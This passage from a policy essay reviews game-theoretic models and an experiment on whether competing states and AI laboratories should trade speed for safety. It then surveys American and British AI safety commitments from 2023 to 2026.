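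The danger also grows if the loser's work can cause the disaster. In the basic model only the winner's safety matters, but Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both states run risky tests along the way. Each state's precautions then remove only part of the total danger but slow it down as much as before. Each may take half as much care as in the basic model if enmity is at its maximum, there is no information about capabilities, and both states contribute equally to the danger. This would apply to frontier AI if a laboratory could lose control of a system during training, long before anyone had won.

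### Safer technology and frustrated laggards

A state can also wait until it understands a technology better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a race over many rounds in which two states gain knowledge at unpredictable times. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a disaster for both states. A state that fully masters the technology can use it safely, so waiting makes sense unless the rival may act first.

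In one example, enmity is low, one state is ahead, and the weaker version of the technology carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the most powerful version carries a risk below about 17%, both states deploy it at once. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above about 20% the leader can as well. If engineers cut the most powerful version's risk from just above 17% to just below, each use would be slightly safer but the whole race would be more dangerous, because both states would then deploy it at once. This is an example of *risk compensation*, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster.

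Past a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the overall risk. That level is lower for bitter rivals, because they would have deployed the dangerous version anyway. Safety research is therefore most likely to increase the risk when the competing states were still being fairly careful.

Stafford and colleagues also disagree in part with the Oxford model about close races. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard waits, and the danger rises as it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable, it can win from behind only by cutting corners, so the danger falls as it catches up. China, some months behind and short of chips, looks more like a capable laggard than a hopeless one. A longer American lead might therefore give American laboratories more time for precautions but also give Chinese laboratories a reason to abandon theirs. In a companion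 draft, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest that the leader can sometimes prevent this by sharing other discoveries if the laggard agrees to leave one kind of technology alone.

### How much of the hurry comes from the contest

A competitor may hurry to beat its rivals. It may also hurry because it ignores part of the risk it creates, since much of the damage from a disaster would fall on others. Gan (2026) tries to separate these causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, using a model of three competing laboratories.

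The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides what share of its compute to devote to making its models more capable. If it devotes less, progress slows and safety researchers have more time to learn before the most dangerous stage. Racing laboratories devote 50% of their compute to this, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served their joint interests, they would devote 0.06%, take 69 months and face a chance of about 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

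Gan measures danger as a total that builds up month by month. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers that total by at least 0.25 percentage points. A racing laboratory accepts the delay only if it lowers the total by at least 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 come from ordinary impatience, 0.5 from the laboratory counting only a third of the danger it creates, and about 7.5 from its wish to win.

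The contest and the laboratories' failure to count all the danger they create both raise the risk, and the share attributed to the contest depends on which cause is removed first. If the contest is removed first, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the difference between racing and the common rule. If the contest is removed second, it explains only 39% of the difference. The average of the two shares is 65%, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% rather than 75%. No single split is correct, because each cause strengthens the other.

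Gan also set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed, so the contest's large role follows partly from the assumptions. The calculation does show that impatience and disregard for others are not enough to explain such a fast race if laboratories believe that the danger is 75%. But many laboratories may believe that it is much lower.

Gan's result for a single cautious laboratory bears on premise 2. If one of the three laboratories slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow too, from 50% of their compute to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. The rivals' response depends on how valuable the prize is compared with what the losers keep, and for some values they would react to a small slowdown by speeding up. The model also describes companies in one country, whereas a state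 competing for military power has no customers to fall back on if it loses, so it may care more about winning.

### An experiment with paired volunteers

People may not follow their incentives as exactly as the competitors in these models do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had volunteers race each other for small sums of money. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform, and 340 completed the experiment.

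Each participant played a company competing with one other company. In every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid better at once:

- if both chose Safe, each earned 1 point;
- if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2 points;
- if they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6.

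The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the points.

Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The risk of a setback was proportional to how often the player had chosen Unsafe. A player who always chose it faced a risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

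The main analysis covers 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's general taste for risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict that person's choices in the race. The data supported neither hypothesis. Participants chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time in the 90% group and 55.8% in the 60% group, and their choice of gamble did not predict their choices in the race.

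The researchers added the 10% group months later, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This suggests people do respond to risk when the difference is large enough. But the timing was different, and 69% of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group, so something other than the risk may explain part of the gap.

Under the rules, the smallest lead wins the whole prize, which helps to explain why people took risks even in the 90% group. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once runs a 10% risk of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, for an average of about 99 points.

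After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient is about 0.6, which means that the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. The form of analysis they had registered beforehand, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, gives a coefficient of only 0.28, just short of statistical significance.

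The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, players who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this link was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or slightly reversed. These correlations also do not prove that one choice caused the next, because each choice in the game depends on everything that came before.

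The experiment with paired volunteers can show how people respond to a visible competitor when the rules reward speed. Many volunteers seem to have matched their competitor's behaviour, even when they bore the risk themselves. If governments behave similarly, a state's visible recklessness would spread to its rival, and perhaps its visible care would too. But the experiment had no group without a competitor, so it cannot show that rivalry itself made anyone less careful. A setback also hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas losing control of AI would hurt both states. Governments decide over months, with advisers and much more than £2 at stake. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt, helped to fund the work, though Fernández Domingos and Han reported their failed hypotheses.

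### Whether care has to cost speed

All these models assume that precautions slow a competitor down. Many engineers would object that safety and capability help each other. Customers do not want an AI system that ignores instructions or invents facts. Researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make AI do what people want, and it also turned language models into useful assistants. Safety and capability are linked in weapons too. The Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were dangerous and also performed poorly.

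The objection is right about much of what people call safety work. Competitors will do that work without any agreement because it helps them win. In the Oxford model it belongs under capability, and *s* covers only the care that slows development. Some measures clearly do slow it because they consist largely of delay, such as testing longer before release, withholding a finished model or stopping a training run that behaves strangely.

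In the model, the risk of disaster also falls when precautions slow teams down less. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 1 that know each other's capability, the risk falls from 0.67 to 0.42 if full precautions slow a team half as much as before, and to about 0.10 if the slowdown is a tenth as large. Some risk remains because two teams that are almost level will give up precautions to get ahead, even when the gain in speed is small. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest steering research towards methods in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

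Competitors may also respond to better safety by going faster. In Gan's model, safety research that is 25% more productive would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the laboratories kept their pace. But they speed up, so the risk falls only to 66%. Most of the benefit remains in this case, but in the example from Stafford and colleagues, a small improvement in safety could make matters worse. If every laboratory in Gan's model had to spend 25% of its compute on safety rather than 5%, the risk would still be 54%, compared with about 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits, would not slow the laboratories down.

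Opponents of restraint cannot easily use this objection themselves, because premise 1 is false for any precaution that costs no speed.

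## When a state gains by pausing though its rival does not

Precautions that slow a state down make its rival more likely to win. Whether the state should accept that risk depends on how much it would lose by coming second (premise 4) and how that loss compares with a catastrophe (premise 5). Under some assumptions, a state does better by pausing even if its rival carries on.

### How large the winner's advantage would be

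People who want to race usually expect the winner to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough superiority, technological and otherwise, to dominate the world. They expect this mainly because AI would speed up research. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers thought it at least as likely as not that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

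If that happened, a six-month lead would be worth five years of progress at the old pace. But the rival would still be only six months behind by the calendar, so the leader would have about six months to turn its better technology into control over the rival.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any leader would get far enough ahead. They number the levels of AI capability and point out that AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 without overwhelming one at level 29. A decisive advantage may therefore need a long lead, and they give several reasons why long leads are hard to build:

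- Advancing the frontier takes ever more compute and data, while followers can copy.
- Spies can steal models. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are at level 2 or 3, and stopping a determined great power takes level 5.
- A state about to fall far behind could sabotage the leader's data centres or attack them with missiles.
- Military strength depends partly on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and robotics is improving too slowly to build them all quickly.

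The obvious reply is that self-improving AI could open a wide gap before rivals could respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that such rapid progress would also make loss of control more likely, and if that happened, no state would hold the advantage. This answer will not persuade someone who thinks AI is easy to control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not consider any of their objections conclusive.

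Theft makes a victory less lasting, which weakens premise 4 of the argument against restraint. But it also lets a follower catch up almost at once, which strengthens premise 3, that rivals are close enough to overtake.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put their conclusions into a payoff table. Each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, the state that races gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the sense that racing is no longer strictly dominant. It never does worse than holding back, and it has a higher expected payoff if there is any chance that the rival races.

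Their case for restraint therefore also depends on how the rival responds. They argue that because neither the United States nor China is yet racing in earnest, a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. They also mention that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory, but they leave this out of the table.

### A model in which catastrophe can be worse than defeat

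Roussel and colleagues include it. In their model two states each choose once, either to pause or to race. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, its AI causes a catastrophe with probability 0.15. A state that pauses can still win, only more slowly, and its AI is always safe. The model has four variables:

- *Δ* is the leader's advantage in capability.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all).
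- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled AI to each state.
- *σ* is uncertainty, which in the formulas works as luck.

A safe win is worth 1 to a state, defeat by a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states. If *W* = 1, defeat is worth 0, so *C* = 1 means a catastrophe is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory. Premise 5 amounts to the claim that *C* is small.

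If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). A state that races while the other pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in extra capability. Each state then has two thresholds, one for each choice its rival can make. With *b* = 0.15/σ, the thresholds are as follows.

| | If the rival pauses | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses when *C* is at least** | (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*b*))(1 − *P*) − 1 | (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*b* − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1 |
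| **Laggard pauses when *C* is at least** | (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*b*))*P* − 1 | (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^*b* − 1)*P* − 1 |

The leader's thresholds are lower because it will probably win anyway, so racing adds less to its chances. Four outcomes are possible: both states race, both pause, they face a trust dilemma in which joint pausing and joint racing are both stable, or the leader pauses while the laggard races.

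When *W* = 1, σ = 0.2 and the states are level, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both race if *C* is below about 0.76. They face a trust dilemma if *C* is between 0.76 and about 2.16. Above that, each state pauses whatever the other does. At *C* = 1 the payoffs are as follows, with the American payoff first.

| Level states, *C* = 1 | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.22, 0.48 |
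| **United States races** | 0.48, 0.22 | 0.28, 0.28 |

If the United States pauses, it gains little if China also pauses and loses more if China races. Pausing would therefore be worthwhile only if the United States were at least about 70% confident that China would pause too.

A lead changes this. With Δ = 0.3, the leader has an 82% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. The leader pauses against a racing laggard whenever *C* is above about 0.15, and the laggard races against a pausing leader as long as *C* is below about 1.88. So at *C* = 1, the leader pauses and the laggard races. This raises the laggard's chance of winning from about 18% to 32%, but the leader is still better off than if it had raced too.

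| Δ = 0.3 | Both race | Only the laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader wins safely | 69% | 68% |
| Laggard wins safely | 16% | 27% |
| Catastrophe | 15% | 5% |

By pausing alone, the leader gives up less than two percentage points of its chance of a safe victory and reduces the risk of catastrophe by about ten points. Some of the victories it gives up would have ended in catastrophe. Premises 1 and 2 hold in this example, since restraint slows the leader but not the rival, but the conclusion that the leader should not hold back alone is false.

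The result also depends heavily on premise 4. The next table gives the thresholds for level states under other values of *W* and σ.

| *W* | σ | A joint pause is stable from *C* = | Each state pauses regardless from *C* = |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.58 |

If the runner-up keeps half the value of winning, a joint pause is stable regardless of how much harm a catastrophe would do. A state can change *W* on its own by preparing to withstand a stronger rival. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend such preparation for the United States, including ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They present it as neither a way to win the race nor a way to slow it, but it would also reduce what a state gives up by pausing.

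### How far to trust the thresholds

Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% risk after looking at several surveys, rather than taking it directly from one. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%. In one large survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of a comparable disaster. In an older survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%.

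The model also uses 0.15 for both the danger of racing and the speed that racing gains. If racing carried a 5% risk but gained the same speed, the thresholds for level states would rise from 0.76 and 2.16 to about 4.3 and 9.6. A government that thought catastrophe three times as bad as defeat would then race.

Someone who considers extinction a hundred times worse than defeat would still be far above both thresholds. Their main question is whether pausing alone lowers the total risk of catastrophe, which depends on how careless the rival is. Suppose the gain in speed stays the same but the rival's AI is more dangerous than one's own. If the states are level, pausing alone lowers the total risk unless the rival's AI is more than about 2.8 times as dangerous. For a leader with Δ = 0.3, the figure is about six times. The argument that a pause leaves AI to someone less careful therefore holds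 only if the rival is much less careful, and the difference must be larger still if the pausing state is ahead.

The model treats a pause as a fixed handicap, and even if both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. The model therefore describes careful development better than a ban. Since each state chooses only once, a leader cannot pause for six months, watch the laggard and then resume. Roussel and colleagues expect that in a longer game a state would pause until another month of safety work was worth less than getting ahead. They also acknowledge that the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence, a possibility the model excludes. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas some state always wins.

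Governments act on their own estimates of *C*, which Roussel and colleagues argue are rising. They cite the safety institutes founded since 2023 and a poll that year in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. This is weak evidence of what the people who would order a pause believe. Estimates may also differ between states. If the United States and China were level, and American leaders put *C* above 2.16 while Chinese leaders put it below 0.76, the United States would do best to pause and China would do best to race.

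### When competitors can respond to each other

Real competitors can change speed as they go. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each, at every moment, choose any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, which is slower than full speed. There is no risk of disaster while the more advanced firm's AI stays within what safety researchers can handle. Once it goes beyond that, a disaster that ends both firms' profits may occur at any time, at a rate called the *hazard*. *Pacing* means developing at rate *g*, so that AI never gets ahead of safety.

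A firm's progress raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at rate α − β. If both pace, it grows at rate *g*(α − β). With a constant hazard, joint pacing gives up growth of (1 − *g*)(α − β) but avoids the hazard, so both firms prefer it when the hazard is at least that large. For *g* = 0.5 and α − β = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.1, or roughly a 10% chance of disaster a year if the unit of time is a year.

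That both firms prefer joint pacing does not mean that they will get it. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of (1 − *g*)α, which is more, because the rival does not slow down in return. If α = 0.5 and β = 0.3, this second cutoff is 0.25. There are then three cases when each firm responds only to the current positions:

- If the hazard is below 0.1, joint racing is an equilibrium, and firms that start level with safety do not pace forever in any equilibrium.
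- If the hazard is between 0.1 and 0.25, joint racing and joint pacing are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above 0.25, joint pacing is an equilibrium and joint racing is not.

In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. A leader that is not too far beyond what is safe slows down first, and once its lead is gone, both firms pace. Above the second cutoff, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. In the middle case, it loses by slowing down against such a rival, though perhaps not by much. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slowed until such a rival caught up earned 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 from racing at once.

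Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. At *g* = 0.8 the cutoffs in the example fall to 0.04 and 0.1, because the firms can keep to a faster pace and so give up less growth. This result is more hopeful than in Stafford and colleagues' example, where a small improvement in safety made both states rush. But if safety has fallen very far behind, the leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and the danger would continue in the meantime.

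Pacing becomes harder when a firm can hide what it has built. If rivals see a new model only when it is released, a firm could race in secret and build up a lead before anyone responded. In the example, with a hazard of 0.15 and future profits discounted at 30% a year, the firms can sustain pacing only if they release models within about 1.8 years of building them. With a hazard of 0.11, the limit is about four months. Above the second cutoff, secrecy no longer matters. To counter secrecy, Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to report on unreleased models.

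In the 2013 Oxford model, knowing who is ahead increases the danger, because teams choose their level of care only once and a leader cannot respond when the runner-up takes less care. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to notice and do the same, so it gains less from speeding up. Openness is therefore most useful when competitors can see a change of pace early enough to respond.

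Two features limit how well the model fits governments. Danger begins only when a firm releases an AI system, so a firm cannot lose control of one during training. The race also has no end, so a firm that falls behind loses profit gradually and can always race again, whereas a state whose rival gains a decisive strategic advantage might have no second chance. Fudenberg and Koh say only that their results might apply to the United States and China.

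### Why a shared danger may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the last stage of a race, when either state could deploy human-level AI and the first to do so takes nearly everything. Suppose that the AI is worth *V*, costs *I* to deploy and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both states suffer a loss *D*. If the second state gets no share of the prize, the payoffs are:

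- π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I* for the first to deploy;
- −(1 − π)*D* for the other.

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)*D*, is the same whether the state or its rival deploys first, so it doesn't affect which is better. Going first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however large *D* is. But deploying has a positive expected value only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*. In it, each state hurries to deploy something it expects to do more harm than good.

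With π = 0.8, *I* = 10 and *D* = 100, the region runs from *V* = 12.5 to *V* = 37.5. At *V* = 30, deploying is worth −6 and letting the rival deploy is worth −20. A worse disaster makes the region larger. If *D* rises to 1,000, the lower end stays at 12.5 and the upper end rises to 262.5.

A state hurries more if it believes its rival is less careful. If π is 0.85 at home and 0.75 abroad, going first is worth an extra 0.1 × *D*, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The states that fear disaster most can then be the quickest to deploy. If each state thinks it is the more careful one, both speed up, even though at least one must be wrong.

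Tan's conclusion depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other deploys at once with the same risk. If waiting meant that neither deployed, a state would get 0 by waiting and −6 by deploying, so it would wait. This is why Tan contrasts the AI race with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not launch its missiles survives as long as its enemy does not launch either. The assumption may be right for the last days of a race, but it is hard to justify years earlier, when a pause could still give engineers time to raise π.

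Tan also argues that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because the prize would remain. But a disaster that convinced both states that AI was harder to control would lower their estimate of π. If the estimate fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the lower end of the suicide region would double to 25. Sharing the prize can also eliminate the region, as it does in the example with *D* = 100 if the second state receives 40% of the value.

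As Tan describes their work, Abraham and colleagues start from a prisoner's dilemma but find that joint restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. This makes the dispute between the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma look smaller than the names suggest. Katzke and Futerman believe that the danger is already large enough for joint restraint to be stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise suggests that adding shared risks to the game could create conditions for cooperation. Tan disagrees with all of them about whether a larger danger changes the choice at all.

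| Source | Effect of a larger shared danger | When a state should hold back alone |
|---|---|---|
| Abraham and colleagues | Turns a prisoner's dilemma into a game where joint restraint is stable | Not if it is sure that the rival will race |
| Katzke and Futerman | Makes a joint pause better than winning | Not if it is sure that the rival will race |
| Tan | None, once either state could deploy | Never |
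| Roussel and colleagues | Moves the states from racing towards pausing | If catastrophe is much worse than defeat, or somewhat worse and the state is well ahead |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Makes pacing stable, then rules out joint racing | If it is ahead and the hazard is high |

These models disagree mostly because they describe different stages of the race. Tan's model fits two states about to deploy, when the prize is large and the danger is the same whoever goes first. The model by Roussel and colleagues fits an earlier stage, when a careful state can still win and its victory would be safer than its rival's. The earlier stage is the better description of the present, because the United States is some months ahead and nobody has built superintelligence. An American pause now could therefore be worthwhile even if China raced, as long as American leaders thought a catastrophe clearly worse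 than defeat and the lead was large compared with what the country would lose by pausing. Nobody can say whether the lead is large enough, because it is measured in months and Δ has no unit.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A state might also pause and threaten to stop any rival that does not. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and called it *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the proposal, a state that saw a rival building superintelligence would first sabotage the project in secret, then launch open cyberattacks, and bomb its data centres only as a last resort. If every state expected this response, none would try to build superintelligence.

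A threat of sabotage can deter a state from racing even if the sabotage might fail. In Roussel and colleagues' model, suppose two evenly matched states consider catastrophe no worse than defeat (*C* = 0), with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.2. Racing against a state that pauses is worth 0.58, and a joint pause is worth 0.50. If sabotage leaves the racing state with nothing, a 14% chance of it is enough to make racing the worse choice. A rival with a one-in-two chance of noticing the project and a one-in-three chance of then stopping it would have about a 17% chance of success. This calculation leaves out the consequences of carrying out the threat, which could include war.

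Large data centres are easy to find now, but AI projects may become harder to detect as better algorithms, better chips and methods for training across many sites let states make more progress without such centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think sabotage could slow AI development for a while but not stop it permanently. A state might also attack a building because it mistakenly believed its rival was hiding a project there.

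Cyberattacks have seldom done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between capable states, and AI may help defenders find and repair weaknesses. If sabotage stopped working, a state would have only missiles to use against a rival's AI projects. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they add that either might take the risk if it saw the other's AI improving itself rapidly, as the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962. A race without the threat of attack also makes war more likely, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not claim to know whether a race is more dangerous with that threat or without it.

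It is also unclear what would justify an attack. A nuclear test is a recognisable event, but AI becomes more capable gradually, and two governments may disagree about when a system has become too dangerous. The threat deters only if the rival's leaders know about it and believe it. Each state would have to tell the other what size of training run or level of capability would trigger an attack, and revise that limit as training methods improved.

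## What the United States, the United Kingdom and their laboratories did with their safety commitments

Between 2023 and 2026 the American and British governments and the largest laboratories made several safety commitments, then weakened or dropped many of them, often blaming competition. If fear of China really caused a change, the change should follow news of Chinese progress, and the people who made the change should act on the same fear in their other decisions.

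### American rules since 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. The order did not limit training or require companies to get permission to release a model, so it cannot have slowed research much. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

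Trump said he repealed Biden's executive order on AI because such rules held back American innovation and leadership. But the Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, six months before DeepSeek's R1 alarmed Washington, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Ideology and a general dislike of regulation seem enough to explain the repeal.

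The voluntary part of the system remained in place. In June 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told a House committee that CAISI, the government's testing centre, would keep its agreements with companies. Clark (2025) added that Anthropic tested models with the government before release but kept "full autonomy" over whether to release them.

The administration named its AI Action Plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. To win that race, the administration directed agencies to remove rules, speed up permits for data centres and steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws. It kept government testing in place, directing CAISI to examine frontier models for national-security risks, and backed research on understanding and controlling AI.

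In June 2026 alarm over Anthropic's Mythos, which the company would not release to the public, led Trump to restore some government review. A draft order in May gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before release, and the companies wanted 14. The order Trump signed sets the period at 30 days and makes testing voluntary, whereas The Next Web describes the testing in the draft as mandatory. According to NDTV, Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had called him to warn that the measure would hurt the United States in its race with China.

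This is the clearest case in which the argument about China may have weakened a particular American commitment. The argument's effect is hard to separate from that of the companies' ordinary interest in selling a new model sooner, because both led to the same request. The 30-day delay was also small by the standards of the race, since a company can train its next model while it waits to release the current one.

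Trump still ended up with more review than he had left in place in 2025. PPC Land considers the new order's logic identical to that of the order he revoked. In the same month, the government suspended Fable 5 and a second Anthropic model until the company had improved their security. A visible danger could evidently take priority over the race for a while. In August the White House declined to publish its testing framework, so it remained unclear how the review worked. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected, "We can't have secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026).

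### The White House Accord and the new Congress

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

- controls on its models during training and use, covering hacking, biological and chemical threats, and unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team to check that the controls work;
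- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the board to receive the reports.

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and the signatories accepted that its steps might later become law. They did not promise to slow down, to withhold a model that failed an audit or to publish what the auditors found.

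Trump presented the accord as part of the competition. "You're going to have a winner and a loser," he said at the signing (IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Two weeks earlier he had blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the dangers. On 4 October he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the force will consult companies, consumers and religious groups. Its purpose is to keep America in the lead, but it must also report on the risks within 120 days, by early February 2027 (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). Trump's tolerance for rules varied that autumn, and by November he sounded more open to guardrails, but his view of the race hardly changed.

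Congress may now go further. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes proposals for federal safety standards, compulsory incident reports, continuous outside evaluation and a "kill switch" for some companies' systems. No proposal has clear majority support yet, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. If every Democrat voted to override him, they would still need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

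Of these bills, the FRONTIER Act has advanced furthest. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. It covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, the threshold in Biden's order. The original text would have barred states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force. She also plans to add audits for AI that helps build its successors with little human involvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

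### Lobbying and the China argument

American companies have used China as an argument against regulation since well before the current AI race. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on facial recognition could leave the United States behind Chinese competitors. Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 2025 telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects these cases and quotes Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, who calls it an open secret in Washington that tying a proposal to China gets it passed. Some of these people surely believe what they say, and a company's interest in a conclusion does not make it false, but the companies would want fewer rules even if China had no AI industry.

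They also make arguments that do not involve China. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that replacing state AI laws with a single federal standard would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

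In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from the budget bill. In December, President Trump pursued much the same aim as the ban through an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws.

The administration's chip policy also suggests that fear of China doesn't drive everything it does. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped yet. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But a government that thought a few weeks of safety review might make it lose the race should have worried more about those chips.

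### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Britain's two main commitments were to test frontier models and to regulate the companies that build them. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute. In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the promise in vaguer terms.

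The institute still exists, but in February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said that it would concentrate on crime and national security, not on bias or freedom of speech. He also said that its work would not change. Days earlier, in Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked excessive AI regulation, so the British government probably chose the new name partly to please the United States. But the institute had always put most of its effort into dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, so the renaming is weak evidence that Britain had given up on safety.

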